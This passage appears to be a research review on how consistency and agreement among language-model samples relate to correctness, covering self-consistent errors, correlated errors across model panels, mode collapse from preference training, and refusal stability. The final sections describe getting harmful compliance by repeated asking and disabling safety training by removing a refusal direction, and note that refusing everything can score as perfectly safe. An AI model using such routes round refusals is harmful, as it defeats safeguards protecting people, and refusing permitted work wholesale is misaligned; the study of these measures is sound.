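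C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples match and the other two each give an answer no other sample gives, C is 12/30, or 0.4.

### Agreement as a reason to trust an answer

Agreement has a better record when an evaluator uses it to decide which answers to trust. Across eight open-weight models and five benchmarks, Althoubi found that entropy over eight sampled answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

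The largest of these studies on agents is Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) each attempted 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Each question required searching for documents and combining facts from them. Mehta counted an agent as consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, a looser condition than giving identical answers. Agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they were consistent, depending on the model, and 41–65% of the time on questions where they followed four or more sequences.

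Some of that gap comes from question difficulty, because easy questions tend to produce both similar runs and right answers. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average score and compared questions of similar difficulty. On easy questions, consistency still went with higher accuracy for Gemini (16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude, which was right more than 90% of the time whether or not its runs were consistent. Across all 200 questions, after controlling for difficulty, the correlation between consistency and accuracy remained substantial for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude.

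On the 36 hardest questions, models acted consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic grader marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the key had "Pasek & Paul". In the other 70%, or roughly 36 cases, the model had committed to a wrong answer. Consistent agents were therefore still wrong about 60% of the time on hard questions. Under a more forgiving grading rule, they beat inconsistent agents on these questions by 9 to 16 points, so consistency was still informative, but it wasn't a good enough reason to believe the answer.

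Voting over three runs added at most two points of accuracy. An early wrong search tends to send an agent down a wrong path, and the other runs often make the same mistake. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for three of the four models, which reached 87–88% accuracy while declining 38–46% of the questions. Gemini barely improved. This filter can't catch errors that the agent repeats, which made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four, and repeated runs exposed a smaller share of its mistakes than of any other model's.

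The reliability of unanimous answers varies a lot between tests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) asked several models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of the questions. Its majority answer was wrong on only about ten questions, so about 99% of its unanimous answers must have been right. Ku calls the leading models' errors deterministic because most of the errors that remained after majority voting appeared in all five samples. Voting helped GPT-5 more than that description suggests, since it corrected 18 of the model's roughly 28 wrong first answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

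The results on GPQA are very different. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Agreement correlated weakly with correctness in every comparison, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had less agreement between samples and was slightly more accurate.

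Part of that agreement was about which letter to pick rather than about the science. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. Ding also found that a few GPQA questions seem to have faulty answer keys, so the true error rate may be somewhat lower.

A simple formula accounts for the difference between the two tests. Suppose a model is unanimously right on a share A of the questions and unanimously wrong on a share B. A unanimous answer is then right with probability

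A / (A + B)

For GPT-5 on the law test, B is tiny. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, B is nearly as large as A, if we count 80% agreement as close enough to unanimous. Drawing more samples per question doesn't help, because the model repeats the wrong answers in B every time.

### Errors that survive every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors in B directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's answer at temperature zero, then draw 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and all 15 samples mean the same as it, they call it a self-consistent error. They call any other wrong first answer an inconsistent error. They use the mutual entailment test from semantic entropy to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

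The study tested five Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school science questions (SciQ). Inconsistent errors, which vary across samples, fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, held steady or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes in total, but repeated sampling would miss a larger share of them.

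Next they tested how well existing methods detect each kind of error. They built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so that only the kind of error differed. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ were:

| Detection method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
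| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy went from the best training-free method to slightly worse than chance. For Mistral 12B it fell further, from 0.82 to 0.36. A score below 0.5 is possible because right answers sometimes vary a little between samples, while these errors hardly vary at all, so the method rates the right answers as more likely to be wrong.

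The collapse is partly built into the test, since Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary and then tried to find them by their variation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that semantic entropy was designed to detect confabulations, which are only a subset of hallucinations. Two other results are more informative. The number of self-consistent errors doesn't fall with scale, and the other methods, which don't depend on comparing samples, also did worse on these errors. The trained classifier kept much of its accuracy, so the model's internal activations hold some information about these errors, but the classifier needs examples of right and wrong answers to learn from. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a new score that improves AUROC by more than 13% on average in cases where semantic entropy is confident.

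Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent errors open, but Althoubi has since identified a written chain of reasoning as one contributor. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without it, using the same weights. Althoubi compared the two modes at two model sizes on five benchmarks, and in all ten comparisons the wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. On GPQA, for example, the collision index of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.65 to 0.77. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems that both modes got wrong repeatedly, so the increase doesn't come only from reasoning solving the easier problems and leaving the harder ones.

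Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user is better off with the reasoning model, but its remaining errors are more likely to be mistaken for knowledge.

### Asking a second model

When one model repeats a mistake across samples, a different model may not make it. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second model to their classifier, which helped, as the last row of the table shows. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) likewise found that when one model's samples agree closely, other models disagree with it more when its answer is wrong than when it is right.

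*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing an answer from a fixed pool of twelve solutions per problem, all by one Qwen3 model. Choosing the most common answer solved 36.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Choosing the answer favored by a panel of four models from different companies solved 56.7%, the most that any method could have achieved from that pool. The competition had only 30 problems, but the panel also did better on the six other benchmarks, in some cases only slightly.

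Liu also measured how often the whole panel gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, where a wrong answer can be almost any number. It happened on 3% of GPQA questions and on 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. This result is compatible with the 9.6%, which is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second model got right. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, in a format with just three wrong options.

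More worryingly, they also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across different companies and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. The remedy may therefore weaken as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

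There is a standard formula for how much a panel of k models is worth when their errors have an average correlation r:

effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that a different panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but that dependence was stronger among the most accurate models.

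A second model is still a better check on a repeated answer than a sixteenth sample from the first. But agreement between models warrants much less confidence than one might expect from the number of models.

### From facts to values

These researchers could all count the repeated errors because they had an answer key, which many questions about values lack. If a model gives the same advice on a moral dilemma 15 times out of 15, an evaluator can't tell whether the case belongs in A or B, or estimate how large B is. A classifier like the one Tan and colleagues trained doesn't solve this problem, because someone would first have to label the advice as good or bad.

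Wrong answers also tend to vary less on value questions than in mathematics, where they scatter and the right answer can win a vote with less than half the samples. When the only choice is to help or refuse, all the mistakes land on the same answer, so the vote comes out right only if the model already chooses correctly more than half the time.

Comparing different models has the same problem, because they may share a bias. Kohli exposed one such bias by comparing nine models with 100 human annotators per item. The relation between two sentences is often debatable, so the annotators' majority view served as the standard. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were labeling two sentences as contradictory when most annotators did not. To check moral advice this way, an evaluator would have to collect human judgments and justify the choice of annotators.

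## Why do trained models become more uniform, and when is that a fault?

Much of the agreement between a chatbot's samples comes from the training it gets after pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained continues the same prompt in many ways. Fine-tuning and preference training tend to concentrate its answers on one or a few types, which researchers call mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five identical requests for a joke about coffee. All five times, the model replied that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Such repetition would be welcome if the question were about the dose of a medicine. Training can make samples agree by removing mistakes or by removing good alternatives, and a consistency score rises either way.

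### From a slight preference to near-certainty

Preference training usually penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point, and the penalty has an exact form. Developers look for the model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, where training began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, where R(y) is the answer's reward. Solving for π(y) gives

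π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between two answers a and b are then

π(a)/π(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, the reward for one answer is 0.1 higher, and β is 0.02. The odds of that answer are multiplied by exp(0.1/0.02), or about 148, so a 50:50 split becomes about 99.3:0.7. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.06 bits, and ten samples will all be the same about 93.5% of the time.

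A reward gap of 0.1 is a very weak preference. Reward models are commonly fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer a to b is 1/(1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))). For a gap of 0.1 that share is 52.5%, yet the trained model gives the preferred answer 99 times in 100. If β were 1, the model would split its answers 52.5% to 47.5%, matching the raters. Smaller values of β exaggerate the majority's preference. DPO has the same optimum, so it tends to do the same.

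GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this formula that output can become uniform without bad data or clumsy training. With a weak penalty, even a perfectly trained model would concentrate on the top-rated kind of answer, because that is the optimum. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a rating gap of 0.1 makes the higher-rated answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if the two started out equally likely.

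In mathematics with automatic checking, every right answer usually earns the same reward. The exponentials then cancel in the ratio between any two right answers, so right answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If that model used one valid method 15 times as often as another, perfect training preserves the 15 to 1 ratio, however weak the penalty. Such training makes right answers more common overall but doesn't make the rarer method more common relative to the other.

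GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which it was already more likely to output at the start.

The way models learn may add to the problem. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model learns from the answers it happens to sample, so it reinforces a common answer more often than a rare one of equal quality. In their equation, the logarithm of the ratio between answers a and b grows at the rate

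p(a)A(a) − p(b)A(b)

where p is an answer's current probability and A is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose a model gives one right answer half the time, another 30% of the time and wrong answers otherwise, with a reward of 1 for being right. The average reward is 0.8, both right answers have an advantage of 0.2, and the rate is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04. The more common answer pulls ahead although it is no better.

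Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. In practice, it may not be inevitable among equally good answers, because the pull toward it weakens as wrong answers disappear. Once every sample earns the same reward, no answer has an advantage. How far the collapse goes then depends on when training stops and how strong any penalty opposing it is.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) raises a formal objection to this, proving that under the penalty, every answer the reference model allows keeps some probability, and concluding that mode collapse can't happen. The proof is sound, but a probability of 0.7% is consistent with it, and an evaluator who draws ten samples will usually miss a behavior that rare. The penalty does help, since maximizing reward without one leads to what *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution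 collapse. But a penalty strong enough to preserve variety also preserves worse answers. The title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is stronger than its conference abstract, which claims only that common settings "tend to" produce concentrated optima.

Developers can change the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward so that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely, mostly by raising the reward for rare ones. Many runs on the 1-or-2 task then settled near an even split. On creative requests, a small chat model trained with the adjusted reward scored at least as well on a separate quality test as it did with two standard methods, and it gave slightly more distinct answers. Some of the uniformity that current training produces is therefore a design choice that developers could undo without making the answers worse.

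### Raters like what is familiar

The formula amplifies whatever the raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people favor text that sounds typical, whatever its merits. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and were equally correct. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, where predictability is the probability that a base model (one with pretraining only) assigned to the text.

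*Verbalized Sampling* expresses this as a reward with two parts:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

R_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight of the bias. The data gave an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

Take α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, so that the exponent is 6. Two equally useful answers that the reference model gives 60% and 40% of the time end up at about 92% and 8%. Sampling the reference model at a temperature of one sixth would have the same effect. (The measured weights come from a helpfulness scale and from average probabilities per token, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it narrows any particular model.)

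A model trained this way repeats the familiar answer even when nobody thinks it is better, but it hasn't necessarily lost the others. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five coffee jokes along with their probabilities, they got five different jokes. On creative tasks, such requests raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. So little variation in responses to a plain request may be poor evidence of the range of answers a model can give.

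### What happened to Olmo 3

The formula describes the result of perfect training, and real training stops well short of that. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They compared 13 copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming and contested moral questions. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and calculated the mean distance between the answers' embeddings, excluding any written reasoning.

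The models belong to three lines. The Think line imitates about 2.3 million worked examples by two other models, then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after its imitation stage, imitates another 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources, then goes through the same later stages. RL-Zero skips imitation and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over all tasks. The Instruct line's first figure measures the change from the base model, even though that line starts from a Think model.

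| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety before preference training began. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a model imitating only two teachers learns their narrow range. The Instruct line regained some variety when it moved to a broader mix, then lost 23 points in DPO. The Think line, which had little variety left by then, lost only four points in DPO.

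Reinforcement learning harmed diversity less than one might expect from the formula. Even without a KL penalty, diversity rose slightly in the Think line. This may be partly because the reward mostly depended on whether an answer passed a check, so many different answers could receive the full reward. The training data seem to matter at least as much as the objective, but the lines differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which feature of the data is responsible.

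Switching off the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore the variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change made when the model is used can fix the collapse by itself. But they tested only that one change, and the coffee jokes suggest that a different request can recover a good deal of variety.

Whether a model appears to become more uniform also depends on the score. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while the distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A score that counts shared words would have shown the model becoming more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct the spread in either direction.

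### Ten samples with one meaning

In the extreme case, all of a model's samples mean the same thing. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy is then zero for right and wrong answers alike, so its AUROC on those questions is 0.5 by definition. The model's average uncertainty about each next token distinguished right from wrong answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.603. After training, the model was still somewhat uncertain about its wording, but its samples no longer showed any uncertainty about the answer.

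The 40% figure is uncertain. Liu's main method groups answers that share enough pairs of letters, and grouping by embeddings raises the figure to 79%. The length limit also matters, because longer answers have more room to differ. On the first 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all formed one group fell from 32% to 8% when the limit rose from 40 tokens to 200. But on 200 questions with the same 200-token limit, Liu reports 33.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 8%.

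The comparisons between models are more informative because they use the same method. On the first 200 questions, the share of questions with a single group was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the trained version. The share was much lower for other trained models, at 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a model trained with the Tulu-3 recipe. An evaluator who ranked these models by consistency would put the trained Qwen3 first by a wide margin, largely because of how its developers trained it.

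Liu blames DPO in particular. In a series of models based on Mistral-7B, the share of questions with no variation in the answers was zero for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. On 200 questions, the last two figures amount to three questions and eight, which is weak evidence for singling out one stage. The Think line lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, which also counts against a general rule that DPO is mainly responsible. The two studies measure different things, though, since Liu counts questions with no variation and Karouzos and colleagues average the distance between answers.

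### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives?

The main defense of uniformity is that much of the lost variety was mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model is right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. Sixteen mostly right answers will resemble each other more than a mix of right and wrong ones, and losing variety by making fewer errors isn't a fault.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this defense on the six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the fall in diversity twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. If diversity falls just as much among correct answers, the model has lost real alternatives. If it doesn't fall among them, the model has mostly lost mistakes.

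The split varied a lot by task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the fall remained among correct answers. On the mathematics tasks the figure was 57–64%. For short programs it was 38% on one benchmark, MBPP, and under 10% on another, HumanEval. The defense therefore explains almost all of the lost variety on HumanEval and very little on IFEval. (Embeddings may miss some of the loss in programs. When the researchers compared the structure of correct programs, the Think model's solutions looked more alike than its embedding scores suggested.)

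Losing correct alternatives may not matter, since few people need more than one way to solve an arithmetic problem, but it does make repeated sampling less useful. Voting over 16 answers raised the Think model's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the base model, though the Think model also had far fewer errors left to correct. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, because the samples converged on the misconceptions.

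In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models produced better but less varied stories than the base model. Another model judged their stories better more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from the Think and Instruct models were about as varied as only 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's, and it solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems. Someone who wants one good story is better off with the more uniform models, but a publisher with a thousand customers might prefer more variety.

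The researchers could separate lost mistakes from lost alternatives only on tasks with an answer key. PRISM, which they used to test whether models impose one perspective on contested topics, has no answer key. The Think model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, one of the steepest falls in the study. That loss may include both rambling and reasonable views that the model no longer expresses, and the diversity score can't be used to separate them.

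### When people disagree

Suppose 60% of people hold one view on a question and 40% hold the other. One way to compare a model's answers with this split is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For a model that always gives the majority view, this is

½ × (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4

The table compares four models, treating the majority view as the successful outcome in the consistency score (2p − 1)².

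| The model's answers | Entropy (bits) | (2p − 1)² | Distance from people's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority view | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 60% majority, 40% minority | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 40% majority, 60% minority | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Always the minority view | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The model that matches people exactly gets almost the lowest possible consistency score, while the model furthest from them gets a perfect score. Rewarding entropy instead wouldn't fix this, because the second and third models would get the same score.

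*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) defines distributional alignment as minimizing the distance between the model's distribution of answers and a reference distribution, usually people's. One survey question in the study asks how much priority the US government should give to education spending. Of those polled, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% opposed it. A model that always chose "top priority" would be perfectly consistent, but its total variation distance from the poll's distribution would be about 0.46.

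Jo fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers to such questions and measured the result by Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options lie on the scale. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions held back from training. The best single temperature setting reduced the average only to 0.17. Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across the answers but can't change their ranking. If people split 60:40 and a model leans 70:30 the other way, a higher temperature can bring it close to 50:50 but never past it. Training to match a distribution can also have side effects. A model Jo trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

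A model that simulates a survey should copy public opinion, but a model answering a factual question should not repeat a mistake that most people make. It also should not help with a dangerous request, even if a tenth of the public would. Distributional alignment is one form of pluralistic alignment, the broader idea that models should take reasonable disagreement into account. A model could also do this by describing the range of reasonable views in every answer, or by adopting whichever view a user asks for. It would not be a fault if a model's samples were almost perfectly consistent because it laid out both sides fairly every time.

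### A fixed default, or no way out of it?

A model can also have a strong default and still depart from it when a user has different needs. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. The paper distinguishes default collapse, in which a model concentrates on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which it loses the ability to adopt another perspective on request.

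They studied both by training three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, on everyday decisions where cultures differ. For each of six dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, they trained one copy of each model toward each end. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family, two areas left out of training. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to.

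Mostly, the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the other view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models briefly on that recognition task alone. Both recognition and the ability to take either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while the trained default largely stayed in place. Two models can therefore give the same uniform answers to a neutral prompt, although only one of them can still adapt. (Deployed models learn from many competing objectives, so the loss may be smaller outside this deliberately one-sided experiment.)

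Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy for default collapse in which the developer sets target shares q(s) for the perspectives on a contested question. Training then maximizes reward while staying close to the target, and the resulting share of each perspective is

p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−w) × q(s)^w

where p₀(s) is the share that ordinary preference training would produce and w, between 0 and 1, reflects the strength of the target. Suppose ordinary training gives 99.3:0.7, as in the earlier example, and the target is 60:40. With w = 0.5 the shares are about 94:6, and with w = 0.9 they are about 70:30. Even a fairly strong target leaves the favored view ahead of its intended share.

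In practice, the target proportions of views apply across all the prompts that touch on a given value, because a target for each prompt would require the model to change its stance when someone repeats a request. A model could therefore answer any one prompt the same way every time and still express different views in the right proportions overall. Ten samples of one prompt would show no variety, so an evaluator would have to compare answers across many prompts to find it.

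### Plurality or incoherence

More variation isn't necessarily better either. The Think model's answers on PRISM had become more alike in meaning, as measured by embeddings, but a second model that checks for contradictions still found many between them. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Think model was expressing different viewpoints or failing to hold a coherent one. The Instruct model contradicted itself less often. They read this as a narrowing of its views as well as its phrasing, but it could also mean that the model had become more coherent.

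A survey simulation shows that the amount of variation may be a poor measure of its quality. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models people's answers to 28 questions from an election survey in Taiwan and asked the models to predict the same people's answers to 14 others. They divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio below 1 means the predictions varied too little. This ratio measures variation between simulated people, whose prompts differ, not between repeated samples of one prompt.

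They also tested versions of the models with the safety training disabled, by removing the internal direction associated with refusing. If safety training caused the narrowing, the ratio should rise in all three models. It rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma3. Removing the refusal direction leaves the rest of preference training in place, however, and that could still narrow the answers. A random forest, a standard statistical method with no safety training, had a ratio of 0.72. Some narrowing seems to come with predicting individuals from limited information, because the safest guess is near the average.

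The extra variation in gpt-oss did not improve it, because the share of answers it predicted correctly fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. The original gpt-oss also did badly on the most divisive question, which asks respondents to place themselves between independence and unification with China on a scale from 0 to 10. Its simulated public was more divided than the real one, with a ratio of 1.24, but it gave the right position for only 28% of respondents.

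## What does a stability score say about refusals?

A model that refuses every request has perfect consistency and zero entropy, and it would also get a perfect safety score on a test made up only of harmful prompts. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed its December 2026 safety index to avoid this result. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that a test has to include harmless requests, or "a model that refused everything would receive the highest score". A model that helps with every request is just as consistent, though a test of harmful prompts would at least give it a low safety score.

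### Twenty answers to each harmful prompt

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), the main study of how stable refusals are, tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

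Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of these labels that match the majority label, so 17 refusals out of 20 give a score of 0.85. A prompt that scores below 0.8 counts as unstable, and a prompt "flips" if even one label differs from the others. Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model.

| Model | Mean stability index | Prompts that flipped | Unstable prompts | Answers that refused |
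|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |

Someone who chose among these models by stability would pick Gemma, the most stable, even though it refused the fewest harmful requests. Qwen3 refused the most and tied for least stable.

The table implies that some of Gemma's stability came from helping consistently. A prompt's index equals its share of refusals when refusal is the most common label, and otherwise exceeds that share by at most 1. Gemma's average excess is 0.965 − 0.785 = 0.18, so its most common response was partial or full help on at least 18% of the prompts (about 158). The same subtraction for Qwen3 gives a minimum of 1.3%. Gemma complied fully in about 7% of its answers and Qwen3 in about 1%.

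Larsen warns that a pattern across four models may only reflect differences between model families. The models rank in opposite orders on stability and refusal, but with two of them tied, chance alone would produce that about one time in twelve. Some of the instability also comes from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the copies inconsistently for nine of those prompts. For Llama, this happened on one prompt out of 643. Larsen couldn't run the check on Gemma or Qwen3, so we don't know how much of the gap between them comes from the judge. Counting partial help as refusal lowers the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%.

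The table shows that ranking models by stability can put them in the wrong order for safety, but it doesn't show that stable models tend to be less safe.

Within each model, the relationship is reversed, and prompts with more compliance were less stable, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. Larsen concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests. But much of this correlation comes from how the index is calculated. If a model usually refuses, each answer that complies reduces the majority. Going from 20 refusals out of 20 to 15 lowers the index from 1 to 0.75, and the index starts to rise again only when another label becomes the most common, which doesn't happen on most of these prompts.

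Still, a low score on a harmful prompt is a real warning, because it means that some of the answers weren't refusals.

### Why report stability at all?

Larsen argues for reporting stability because most safety tests use only one answer per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of all 20 on 92.5% of prompts, so a single-sample test would misclassify about 7.5% of them. Three samples raised the match to 95.1% and ten to 97.8%. Single answers were more reliable at low temperatures, matching the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures and publishing stability alongside the usual pass rates.

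This is good advice on sampling, but the "ground truth" in these comparisons is the model's own majority answer. If a model gives dangerous instructions 20 times out of 20, a single sample matches the ground truth. If it gives them three times out of 20, taking more samples makes the evaluator more confident that the model refuses, although an attacker who keeps asking will succeed after about seven attempts on average. Repeated sampling is valuable here mainly because it estimates how often the model complies, which is more useful than the amount of agreement.

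Larsen does consider attackers who ask repeatedly. Among prompts where a model complied at least once, the median expected number of attempts needed to get it to comply was two, which Larsen presents as a danger of instability. But a model that takes two attempts on average complies half the time, so in about half of these cases the model complied at least half the time. The prompts that are easiest to exploit are those where the model always complies, and these get a perfect stability score.

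Larsen also recommends low temperatures where safety is critical. Averaged over the four models, the index was 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1, and the share of prompts that flipped rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. But temperature 1 also had the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some answers at that setting were too incoherent to help anyone, so the low rate may not reflect safer behavior. Even so, lower temperatures made the models more predictable without making them comply less.

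Every prompt in the study was harmful, so Qwen3's refusal rate of 92.5% could mean either that it detects dangerous requests or that it refuses many requests whether or not they are harmful.

### Harmless lookalikes

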